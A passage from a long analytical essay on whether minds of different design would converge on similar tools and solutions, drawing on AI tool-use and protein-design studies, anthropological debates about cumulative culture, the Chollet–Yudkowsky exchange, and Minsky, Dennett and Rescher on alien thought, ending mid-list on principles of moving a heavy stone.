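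Even a tool that works properly has drawbacks. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) calls these the "tool-use tax" and measures them separately from the gain of running the tool. One drawback comes from writing calls in the required format, and the other from following the rest of the protocol. In the problems the paper studies, which contain distracting material, the drawbacks can outweigh the gain. A model that can already do a small sum reliably gains little from a calculator and may make a mistake in using it.

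### Noticing the need and getting the tool

In nearly all these experiments, people identified the models' weaknesses. Researchers knew the models were bad at long calculations and gave them an interpreter. The models only had to decide when to use it, and they weren't always good at that. On one hard problem, Lin and Xu's model ran no code in four of its 16 attempts.

They then changed the training so that, among correct answers containing code, those that used it earlier got more credit. The model now ran code in all 16 attempts, and the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. But its average accuracy across the competition the problem came from did not measurably change. Perhaps the original model had mostly skipped calls it didn't need.

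A model may also recognise that it needs a tool and still not call one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) treats this as a gap between knowing and doing, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise holds that models know when they need a tool, even without reasoning about it first. If so, some failures to use tools are easier to fix than they look, since the model doesn't need to learn anything new about its weaknesses. Such a fix wouldn't help with cases like the multiplication errors described by Bolton and colleagues, where a wrong answer looks about right.

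At least one model has made a tool that it lacked. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5 raw files from a laboratory instrument that measures how pure a chemical sample is. The files were in an undocumented format that normally requires the manufacturer's software. Claude worked out the format, wrote code to read it, and checked the code by reproducing the instrument's totals for all 2,664 scans. It calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. In a related task, it first reported that four peaks had disappeared from a measurement, then checked its work and corrected this to two.

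This meets nearly all of premise 1's requirements. Claude made something it lacked and tested it before relying on it. But the lack was very easy to notice, since a file either opens or doesn't, and Claude could check its work independently against the instrument's totals.

### Two ways to design a protein

Protein design is a harder test. Proteins are chains of chemical units called amino acids, whose order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. To make a protein that sticks to a given target, such as a molecule that helps a cancer hide from the immune system, a designer has to find a shape that fits the target and then a sequence that folds into that shape. Specialised AI models usually do this work.

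In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design both the shapes and the sequences of proteins using only reasoning and ordinary coding tools. In the main experiment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), GPT-6.2 received the structures of five targets and the places where a small protein should attach, and wrote code that generated suitable shapes. The research company Onava then made and tested 322 proteins, of which 35, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. Of those 35, 18 bound to one target and only one bound to another.

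GPT-6.2 produced only the shapes in this experiment. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, supplied the amino-acid sequences for them, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make, so the 10.9% is the result of the whole system.

Separate experiments tested whether GPT-6.2 could write protein sequences. It wrote new sequences for known small binding proteins, and 75 of 88 bound to one target but only 8 of 59 bound to another. Of the 107 sequences it wrote for three new shapes, 14 bound. It also redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind to their target, and 128 of the 182 redesigns still bound. No experiment tested GPT-6.2 on the whole job, from target to final choice of candidates, without specialised help.

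On computer tests, the general models beat specialised ones at some tasks and did much worse at others. OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded on 43.7% of designs that had to build a protein around a required piece, against 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion. The clearest weakness was in predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence. The internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. OpenAI used ESMFold2 as one of its models for screening candidates, so a tool compensated for what the general model did worst. OpenAI's head of life sciences research, Joy Jiao, also said that key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

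Some scientists suspect that the models are partly reproducing proteins from their training data. OpenAI's best reply is that for one new shape, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. That makes simple copying less likely, at least in this case.

Anthropic had taken a different route in August 2026. Its Claude models chose where on each target the proteins should bind and ran specialised protein models as tools to generate, improve and rank the designs. Outside laboratories tested 1,320 proteins, and 354 (26.8%) bound, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. OpenAI's rate was 10.9%, but the two campaigns had different targets and ways of choosing candidates, so the figures are weak evidence of which model is better. Anthropic's larger campaigns could also use up to 12,500 hours on high-end AI chips.

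Both routes support premise 1. Claude got the ability by using specialised models, while GPT-6.2 used a general tool, a programming language, to build part of the ability itself. If general models keep getting better at building abilities this way, they will depend less on someone else having already built the right specialised model.

Borrowing tools didn't remove every difference between minds, even closely related ones. Claude Opus 4.8 designed several proteins that bound to TNFα, a difficult target involved in inflammation. Mythos Preview had the same tools and did better overall, but it designed none that bound to TNFα, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

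### Tools in the physical world

A screwdriver comes with no written description for a model to read, so the model has to recognise it in an image, know what it does, and see that it suits the job. *PhysToolBench* (2025) tested 32 models that take both images and text, including models built for robots and general models that serve as the base for systems that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The test had three levels: recognising a tool's main function, understanding how it works, and making a substitute from nearby objects when the usual tool is missing. It found that the models' understanding of tools was significantly deficient.

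Models have improved a lot since October 2025, but a newer test, *Beyond APIs* (2026), found a similar problem. It asked 13 leading models to list every tool visible in a scene, then choose the ones needed for a task and put them in the right order. The main difficulty was connecting the tools with what the task required, which models failed to do even when they perceived the scene correctly. This is roughly like identifying a coin on a workbench without realising that it would turn a slotted screw.

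This failure is more basic than forgetting to use a calculator, and it matters for premise 1 because a mind in an unfamiliar situation would need to make substitute tools. It could also be temporary, since neither benchmark suggests that the architecture prevents models from learning what objects are good for, and people have written far less about improvising with coins than about Python.

Both benchmarks test judgement and planning, which are only part of using a physical tool. A model could pick the right screwdriver every time and still strip the screw when controlling a robot arm.

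### Where tools compensate poorly

Some tasks are over before a mind can consult a tool. A cup that falls from a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. In that time, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second would write 40, which might be enough for one short tool call but would leave no time to act on the answer. People are also too slow to cushion their own heads in a car crash, so engineers built airbags, which detect the crash and inflate automatically. A slow mind can compensate by building a fast device in advance and letting it do the whole job, but the device will handle only the situations its designer foresaw.

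Skill that nobody has written down is a different obstacle. Claude's protein campaigns depended on a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, the length of a short book. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, thinks this prompt may be the most interesting part of the work, because it explains which tools to use and when, what tends to go wrong, and which scores to trust. Specialists wrote it, as Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* points out, so Claude had expert advice on running the specialised models as well as the models themselves. Anthropic gave Claude the prompt in every version of the campaign, so we can't tell how well it would have done with the tools alone.

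Protein designers could put much of what they knew into words. It's harder to see how someone would write 30,000 tokens that let a robot feel when a screw is about to strip. A mind could still learn such skills by practising, but that is slow, and the tool wouldn't have saved it much effort.

Practice and experiments also take time, however fast a mind thinks. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gives this as the reason AI advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* notes that Claude's design sessions lasted 24 or 48 hours, while laboratory testing takes weeks, and that people and automated machines did all of the physical work. If a round takes two days of design and three weeks of testing, designing the proteins instantly would shorten it by less than a tenth.

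Simulation could reduce the number of laboratory rounds by improving prediction, but it didn't work well enough here to replace the laboratory. None of Claude's 90 designs for one bacterial protein met the standard for binding, and the computer scores had given little indication that they would fail.

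## Individual intelligence and accumulated knowledge

Claude's protein designs relied on specialised models and written advice produced by people. Human toolmakers also rely on earlier work, and some anthropologists think this reliance is so heavy that premise 1 is wrong about individuals. They argue that people get their tools from knowledge that populations build up over many generations, and that a single general intelligence with free hands but none of that knowledge would achieve very little.

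### Stranded in the Arctic

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region wore five layers on their feet and sewed with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They had no trees to burn, so they heated their snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat. They also had no springy wood for a long bow, so they made short, curved bows from driftwood, horn and antler. Because these materials withstand squeezing better than stretching, the Inuit lashed a web of sinew to the back of each bow.

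Boyd and colleagues doubt that any reader could work all this out alone. In 1846, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships at King William Island. The expedition had a select crew, three years' food and an extensive library, and the men had about two years to learn to live there. They all died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and his crew survived two winters there from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds.

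Franklin's case has confounding factors that a controlled experiment would avoid. His men had little reason to learn to hunt seals until food began to run out, and by then scurvy, and perhaps lead from the tins, may have left them too ill to learn much.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better example because they were living in their home environment. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. The group lost the kayak, the bow and the leister, a three-pronged fishing spear. For about 40 years they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish that filled the local streams. They remembered the tools but couldn't work out how to make them. Around 1862, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately.

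This is strong evidence against premise 1 as a claim about small groups, let alone individuals. The Polar Inuit knew what they lacked and that a solution was possible, but still didn't find it in 40 years. The case is much less of a problem for premise 2. All these people had the same kind of brain, and once someone showed them the tools, they could soon do what their neighbours did. If "given tools" means that the tools already exist, the case supports task convergence.

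### The cognitive niche

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Pinker gives individual reasoning more of the credit. People have intuitive theories of objects, places, living things and other minds, and use them to build mental models of how one thing causes another. This lets them invent traps, weapons and ways of removing poison from plants within a lifetime. Their prey can improve its defences only by evolving, which takes far longer.

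Pinker's main example is an account of how Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon catch armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance and fan smoke into it from burning termite nests. Smoke rising elsewhere reveals the other entrances, which the hunters seal. They then put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, after they had dug several holes without finding the animal, a hunter tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others dug where they heard the knot, and found the armadillo.

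Pinker says that the hunters had inherited some of this and improvised the rest. He also thinks that language makes know-how far more valuable, because people can share it. So both sides accept that people reason and learn from each other, but they disagree about what learning from others adds.

Pinker's allies describe copying mainly as a way to save effort, since one person does the work of discovery and everyone else can learn the result easily. Boyd and colleagues reply that saving effort isn't enough to make a population better adapted. When few people copy, copiers do better than those who learn for themselves, so copying spreads. As it spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, and what they copy is more likely to be out of date as conditions change. Copying spreads until it is no better than learning for oneself. At that point the population is no better adapted, on average,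 than if nobody had ever copied.

Culture makes a population better adapted only if it improves the stock of knowledge, and one way it can do this is by keeping small improvements. If a bow is already fairly good but not perfect, about half of tiny changes to its dimensions will make it better, while big changes usually make it worse. Someone who copies the best bow in the village starts close to a good design and can pass on any further improvement. People can also combine one bowyer's shape with another's sinew work without knowing why either helps.

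The kayak keel shows that invention can combine deliberate design, copying and accident. Hunters in West Greenland couldn't shoot from kayaks, because the boat veered off course while they picked up and aimed the gun. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders of European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made cruder copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. These copies worked, and later hunters improved the keel over the next 50 years.

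Boyd and colleagues rightly present this as an example of accidental and gradual innovation. But Reimer also noticed a specific weakness, tried trailing a line behind the boat, and then borrowed an idea from a different kind of vessel. That is almost exactly what premise 1 describes. Reimer's reasoning started the process, though it didn't produce the final design.

### How a population can lose a skill

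Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmanians had lost some of their ancestors' technology. At one site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago.

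Henrich's explanation is that Tasmania had too few people to keep difficult skills going. In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. A typical learner falls short by an amount α. Results vary, however, by an amount measured by β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. The next generation then copies the best of them. The change in average skill per generation is

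Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where ε is a constant, about 0.577. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having the best of N people to copy, which increases with N, but slowly. Average skill rises only if

N > e^(α/β − ε)

Henrich starts from an earlier researcher's estimate that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children and the old, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and gets a pool of about 800 learners (N). The table compares this with a pool of 4,000, using invented values for an easy skill and a hard one.

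| Skill | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Change per generation, N = 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (α = 5, β = 1) | +3.87 | +2.26 |
| Hard (α = 8, β = 1) | +0.87 | −0.74 |

The easy skill needs about 83 learners to keep improving, and the hard one needs about 1,670. So in the model, a fall in population can destroy difficult skills while simple ones continue to improve, even though people are equally intelligent throughout. This fits Tasmania, where stone tools got somewhat finer as bone tools declined.

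Critics dispute both the archaeology and the model. The archaeologist Bassett suggests that Tasmanians may never have fished, and that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals they butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop, and that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. Others think that giving up fish or warm clothing made sense in Tasmania's climate. Henrich points to Tierra del Fuego, which is further from the equator and had similar food sources. People there had bows, nets, sewn clothing and proper canoes. This is a good reply to the climate explanation but weaker evidence for the population explanation, because the two places also differed in many other ways.

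Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best person in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They cite field studies in which people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and simulations in which learning only from parents removes the effect of population size. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper already covered this case. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the critical population the same unless p is zero. They also cite evidence that people learn first from their parents and then from anyone who does noticeably better.

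Vaesen and colleagues raise another objection that is harder to answer. People can make up for losing their best teachers by practising more. Even if they don't, they needn't abandon a difficult tool as soon as they get worse at using it. A group whose catch with nets falls from 100 fish a day to 90 might keep the nets, especially if it now has fewer people to feed.

The two sides also disagree about whether larger populations have more complex tools. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* argues that data from hunter-gatherers plainly contradict models like Henrich's. Henrich and colleagues say that the negative studies counted the wrong people, because tool complexity depends on how many people share information, which can be far more than live in one group. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*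 (Baldini 2013) models separate groups and small social networks, and finds that total population has little effect. The number of people each learner can observe and the accuracy of copying usually matter more. The claim that difficult skills depend on good teachers and accurate copying therefore looks more secure than any specific claim about Tasmania.

### Can a technology improve without understanding?

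In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could set at any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and on where the centre of mass started. Students in Lille took part in chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the settings and speeds from the previous student's last two attempts.

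Average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour at the end of the first person's turn to 146 at the end of the fifth's, out of a possible 154 or so, but participants' understanding didn't improve. When the experimenters showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, the first and last people in the chains both averaged about 4.5 correct answers. In a second version, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't make the wheels improve faster. People who inherited a theory about one of the two factors learned more about that factor and less about the other.

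A group in Lyon noticed a problem with the test, as one of its members recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Participants could answer that the wheels did not differ, which was always wrong. Anyone who assumed that the three answers were correct equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time. The Lyon group built its own wheel, removed that option and asked more questions, and this time participants' understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

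*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster again. Scores on the original type of test didn't track wheel speed, but the quality of people's written theories did, and it rose over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues think the test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing finished ones. They also doubt the experiment can reveal much about how bows or boats evolved, since people chose settings on a computer and never handled the wheel.

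The later results remove most of the support for the claim that people improved the wheel without understanding it. They don't show that understanding caused the improvement, because building faster wheels could also have taught people how wheels work. Understanding probably matters more when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of someone who runs out of the usual materials and often can't adapt a technique without knowing why it worked. Premise 1 is largely about such situations.

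### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The same dispute arose over AI in 2017, when François Chollet published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, AIs design ever better AIs until they far surpass humans. Chollet argued that human intelligence is mostly "externalized" in civilisation, including its books, computers and science, so a better brain alone wouldn't accomplish much. He cited reports that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language or other human abilities. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that an AI with a superhuman brain would likewise be limited by its surroundings.

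Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, answered that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On feral children, he pointed out that the part of the brain that handles vision also develops badly without visual input, though much of its design is presumably genetic. A brain can evolve to depend on anything that is always present in childhood, whether light or other people. Feral children therefore show that a human brain needs company to develop, but not how much of its ability comes from outside.

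Yudkowsky's main example was the board game Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of it over many generations, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo started from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played only against itself and surpassed all human players within three days. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why an AI couldn't do the same for scientific reasoning. Humanity also built up its knowledge without an outside teacher.

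Go is an unusually favourable case, though. The program had the complete rules, could play a game very quickly, and could always determine who had won. Nobody has an equally exact and fast simulator for surviving on King William Island. AlphaGo Zero still refutes the general claim that a single system can't outdo knowledge people built over generations. For any other skill, it matters how quickly and easily the learner can find out whether an attempt worked.

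Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with help from four chess masters. This shows that people often combine their thinking badly. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so the game is weak evidence of how he would have done without them.

Yudkowsky's best point is that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. Chollet had asked whether a human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to drive cars, and asked why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn the same thing. Chollet's argument depends on how much experience an AI would require, which he doesn't estimate.

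### Starting with the written record

According to the cultural-niche view, a mind that had read nearly everything people have written, but had never made anything by hand, would have inherited a huge part of what makes humans capable and would be far better placed than someone who grew up alone in a jungle. Its abilities would be uneven, however, because people have written down some skills more thoroughly than others. Boyd and colleagues say they left out most of the details needed to make and use the Inuit tools they describe. A mind that had memorised their account would know that the needle holes must be narrower than the thread, but it might still sew a boot that leaked. It would learn such skills best from someone who already has them, as Amundsen did.

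The cognitive-niche view makes the gaps look less serious. A mind that understood which materials resist stretching could work out a good deal about making a bow from driftwood and sinew, even if no text explained it. It would need something like the intuitive theories that Pinker attributes to people, and AI models' trouble matching everyday objects to tasks suggests that theirs were still patchy.

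Software would also change the terms of Henrich's equation. People lose skills because each generation relearns them imperfectly. A program can be copied exactly, which makes α zero, so one robot that had learned to sew could pass the whole skill to every robot with the same body. But exact copying also makes β zero, so it produces nothing new. A thousand copies of one model might also try much the same experiments and make the same mistakes, and so contribute less than a thousand different learners.

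The two views differ most about tools that nobody has made yet. Suppose it takes 500 week-long trials to get from existing bows to a much better one. A mind that has to run every trial in turn will need almost ten years, while one that can rule out nine-tenths of them by reasoning will need less than a year.

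## Physical constraints and the number of good solutions

According to premise 3, physical problems have few good solutions because everyone faces the same physics. But some designs fail for every user, such as a bow that snaps, while others fail only for some, such as a bow too stiff for a weak archer to draw. If most designs fail for every user, minds of different design will have to choose from the same short list. If many designs work, or if success depends heavily on the user, they could choose very differently.

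### Minsky's aliens

In his 1985 essay on aliens, Minsky gave two arguments for a related claim, that aliens would think in ways similar to ours. He thought people could therefore converse with them if the aliens cooperated.

Minsky's "economics" argument starts from the limits on every mind's space, time and materials. Fifty features can form about a quadrillion (2^50) different subsets, so a mind that took in each scene as a single whole would almost never meet the same one twice. To learn from experience, it has to group features into objects that it can recognise elsewhere. It also needs goals to decide how to use its time, and a concept of cause to pick out the few features worth acting on. Minsky expects aliens to have all these concepts because they are easy to evolve and seem to have no easily evolved alternatives.

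Minsky's other argument relies on what he calls the sparseness principle, the idea that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow listed Turing machines in order, starting with the smallest sets of rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky thinks that machines which do something similar to counting, but not identical, are so much more complicated that a mind would find ordinary counting many times before finding any of them.

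The principle works because there are few small sets of rules. A Turing machine with two symbols and n states has 2n rules. Each rule specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move, and either a next state or a halt, so the number of possible machines is

(4(n + 1))^(2n)

That gives 64 machines with one state, 20,736 with two and about 17 million with three. But there are about 10^30 strings of 100 binary symbols. Each machine produces at most one string when started on a blank tape, so three-state machines can produce almost none of these strings. Slightly altering a simple machine's output usually gives a string that no equally simple machine produces.

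Minsky's main example is arithmetic. Suppose someone tries to leave out the number 4 by saying that 2 + 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Making everything consistent again only renames the numbers. Suppose instead that they treat 139 and 145 as the same number. Then 6 equals 0, and 4 + 5 equals 3. Minsky says such systems are useless for keeping track of real things. That is a bit too strong, because clocks use such a system, with 12 equal to 0, and GPT-J adds numbers on circles that work the same way.

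Minsky's search also covered only one kind of machine. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram draws a very different lesson from running simple programs. He holds that almost any program whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can behave in as sophisticated a way as anything else. One of his examples, rule 30, determines the next colour of each cell in a row of black and white cells from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are only 2^8, or 256, rules of this type. Yet rule 30 produces a pattern irregular enough to make a good random number generator, and Wolfram says that even fairly basic facts about it remain mysterious. This doesn't refute the sparseness principle, since rule 30 isn't a near copy of arithmetic, but it suggests that Minsky and Bobrow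 might have found more than counting if they had searched other kinds of machine.

Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He thought they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and controlling the physical world. That concession does little to weaken premise 3, which concerns problems of just this kind. It is more damaging that Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. Counting takes a handful of rules, whereas a wagon has wheels, axles, joints and a harness, and a builder can vary every one of them. He even describes the world of computation as more rigid than any real thing. His essay gives reasonable grounds for expecting other minds to have arithmetic, and perhaps concepts such as object and cause, but it gives much less reason to expect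 them to have wagons.

### Forced moves and good tricks

In chess, a forced move is the only legal move that avoids disaster. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), applies the term to design by evolution or by people. All complex molecules tend to break down, so anything alive must take in fresh material and energy, and Dennett would be astonished to find life anywhere without a metabolism. A living thing must also have a boundary, or it would waste effort preserving its surroundings.

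Eyes, by contrast, are optional, since plants live without them. But for a creature moving through clear, well-lit air or water, vision is an efficient and accurate source of information about distant things. Dennett would therefore not be surprised to find eyes on other planets where these conditions hold. He calls a solution a "good trick" if it is optional but so good that many separate searches are likely to find it.

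Dennett's reasoning always has the form "to achieve this goal, do this, given the circumstances", so a solution is universally necessary only if the circumstances are universal. Premise 3's inference from the same physics to the same solutions is therefore rather hasty, since two minds can face the same physics in very different circumstances. Smithsonian Magazine considers whether technology could develop on a planet covered entirely by ocean. Fire can't burn underwater, and there would be no controllable electricity either. Intelligent octopuses on such a planet would live under our laws of physics but have no furnace for smelting copper. A volcanic vent at 400 °C wouldn't melt it, because copper melts at 1,085 °C.

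A move can also be forced for what Dennett calls shallow reasons, which come from history rather than from physics, mathematics or logic, as deep reasons do. Several options were once workable, but because of a historical accident only one is still within reach. For example, someone repairing a machine today may have to use a particular screw thread only because its manufacturer chose it years ago. Minds with a different history wouldn't be bound by that choice.

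Deep reasons for design choices don't guarantee that designs stay alike. Dennett points out that each solution brings its own subproblems. If a coin toss leads two designers to start in different but equally good ways, they will next face different problems. Their designs would then grow further apart even if physics forced every later choice.

Wentworth's question of whether different minds would have the same gaps in their plans remains open, though Dennett's branching suggests that they often wouldn't. For example, someone who plans to cross a lake by boat has to deal with leaks and wind, while someone who plans to walk round it needs food and a path. Even if they agreed completely about what a bucket is for, only the person in the boat would take one to bail out water.

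### Other senses and other sciences

In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues that science comes from an interaction between nature and the beings who study it. Because aliens would differ from us, their science would have different concepts, subject matter and ways of expressing results, even if nature is the same everywhere. Rescher therefore rejects what he calls the "one-world, one-science" argument, that aliens must arrive at the same science as us because they live in the same world. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he adds that intelligent beings needn't develop science at all, because that depends on their bodies, biology and society.

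In a thought experiment from the magazine Physics Today, Jerome Rothstein imagined highly intelligent worms living in cold, black mud on the sea floor, with no eyes, ears or hands. They know the world through touch, temperature and a kind of taste, and can't use the sun or stars to tell the time. *Science is indeed special*, also in Physics Today, describes beings who experience a world of quantum jumps, in which nothing is gradual. Their mathematics is discrete, and a smooth curve would puzzle them. They would be hard to convince that electromagnetic waves exist, but they have sophisticated nanotechnology.

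Human physics already contains some of this variety. Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, points out that mechanics doesn't have to treat mass as a basic quantity alongside length and time. In the system that astronomers once used, a body's mass is defined by how strongly it attracts other things, so that the acceleration it causes at a distance r is simply

a = M / r²

Mass then has units of length cubed divided by time squared. The Earth's mass is about 3.99 × 10^14 m³/s². At the surface, 6.37 million metres from the centre, the formula gives 9.8 m/s², the same as the modern textbook calculation using kilograms and a separate gravitational constant.

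Swartz's other example is quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the 1920s in two versions, one based on waves and the other on grids of numbers called matrices. He suggests that a civilisation with only one of these kinds of mathematics wouldn't recognise physics written in the other. That may well be right, but the two versions are equivalent, so they make the same predictions and an engineer could design a laser with either.

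Rescher's objection is therefore much stronger against shared science than against shared solutions. The Inuit made effective sinew-backed bows without a mathematical theory of tension. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, ask whether even technologically advanced aliens would have any science. If technology can get far without it, two peoples could disagree about all of physics, or have no physics at all, and still build similar boats.

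However, concepts affect what a mind will think of trying. In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us* (2026), the physicist Daniel Whiteson separates the claim that our laws hold everywhere, which has good evidence, from the claim that everyone must discover them. The same distinction applies to solutions. Radio would work for Rothstein's worms, but they might never look for it. Premise 3 could therefore be true of them even if premise 4, that different minds find similar solutions, was false.

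Minds may also fail to converge on the same solutions because they want different things. Bennett (2021), in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, argues that a creature's senses, body, surroundings and "compulsions", such as hunger and pain, together define the task it faces. A non-human intelligence might face an entirely different task and construct an entirely different solution. Wolfram describes technology as the use of things in the world for human purposes. People knew about magnetic rocks before they had any use for magnetism, and he thinks most of nature still has no connection with anything we want.

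Minds with different goals may face different problems, which limits how often solution convergence applies but doesn't show that it is false. The claim is that different minds would solve the same physical problem in similar ways, so aliens who never want to move a stone aren't a counterexample. Minds with unusual architectures can also face ordinary tasks, as when people ask an AI to move a stone.

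Wolfram's most radical suggestion is that an alien intelligence might experience different laws of physics. This would undermine premise 3, but it depends on his speculative theory that physical reality is one way of sampling an abstract object containing all possible computations. Experiencing different laws also seems unlikely to help a mind that had to move the same stone along the same road.

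### Moving a two-tonne stone

Suppose some people want to drag a two-tonne stone across level ground. The force they need is the coefficient of friction, μ, times the stone's mass times the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.5, this comes to

F = μmg = 0.5 × 2,000 × 9.8 = 9,800 newtons

If each person can keep up a pull of 300 newtons, the job takes 33 people. If they reduce μ to 0.05, the force falls to 980 newtons and four people are enough. Carrying the stone would mean supporting its whole weight of 19,600 newtons, which would take 66 people at 300 newtons each.

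These forces don't depend on how anyone's brain works. They would all double on a planet with twice the gravity, but reducing μ from 0.5 to 0.05 would still cut the force needed to drag the stone to a tenth. Any mind that wants to move heavy stones gains by reducing friction, though some gain more than others. An alien that could pull 10,000 newtons could drag this stone alone without reducing friction, using 9.8 megajoules of energy per kilometre instead of about one. If food were plentiful, it might never look for an easier way.

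People can reduce the resistance in at least four ways.

| Method | How it works | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log rollers | The logs roll under the stone, so little slides | Straight logs, firm ground, and someone to keep moving logs from the back to the front |
| Cart | The sliding happens at the axle, which is small and greased | Strong axles and a firm road |
| Sledge on wet sand | Damp grains cling together, so less sand piles up in front | Sand and the right amount of water |
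| Boat | The water carries the weight | A waterway, and a hull that can displace more than two cubic metres of water |

A wheel helps because its rim travels much further than the surface of its axle. If the axle's radius is 3 cm, the wheel's is 30 cm, and μ at the axle is 0.3, friction at the axle resists the pull only as much as dragging the load over ground with a μ of 0.03 would. The road adds further resistance. Wet sand helps less than the other methods. If it halved the friction, the job would still take 17 people.

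The tighter the constraints, the fewer of these solutions are good. With 40 people, every method works, including dragging the bare stone. Ten people can pull only 3,000 newtons, so they need a method that lowers μ to about 0.15, which rules out both the bare stone and the wet sand. Without a river, they can't use the boat either. A slope that rises five metres in every hundred adds another 980 newtons whatever the method, so the team of four would need seven people. The claim that a problem has few good solutions is therefore more accurate for problems people can only just solve than for ones they can solve easily.

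The number of stones also matters. If the journey takes two days, dragging the bare stone uses 66 person-days and a cart with a team of four uses eight, so the cart saves 58 person-days per stone. If building the cart and the road takes 580 person-days, the villagers must move ten stones to save as much work as the building took. Two villages with the same kind of brains and the same physics could therefore both be right to choose different methods, if one wants a single stone and the other wants a hundred.

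### Principle, mechanism and artefact

As with the spear, the bow and the rifle, the number of solutions here depends on the level of description. Three levels are enough for most purposes:

- The principle is the physical relation that a solution exploits. Here, less friction means that less force will move the stone.
- The mechanism is the way that parts or materials put the principle to work, such as by rolling or floating.
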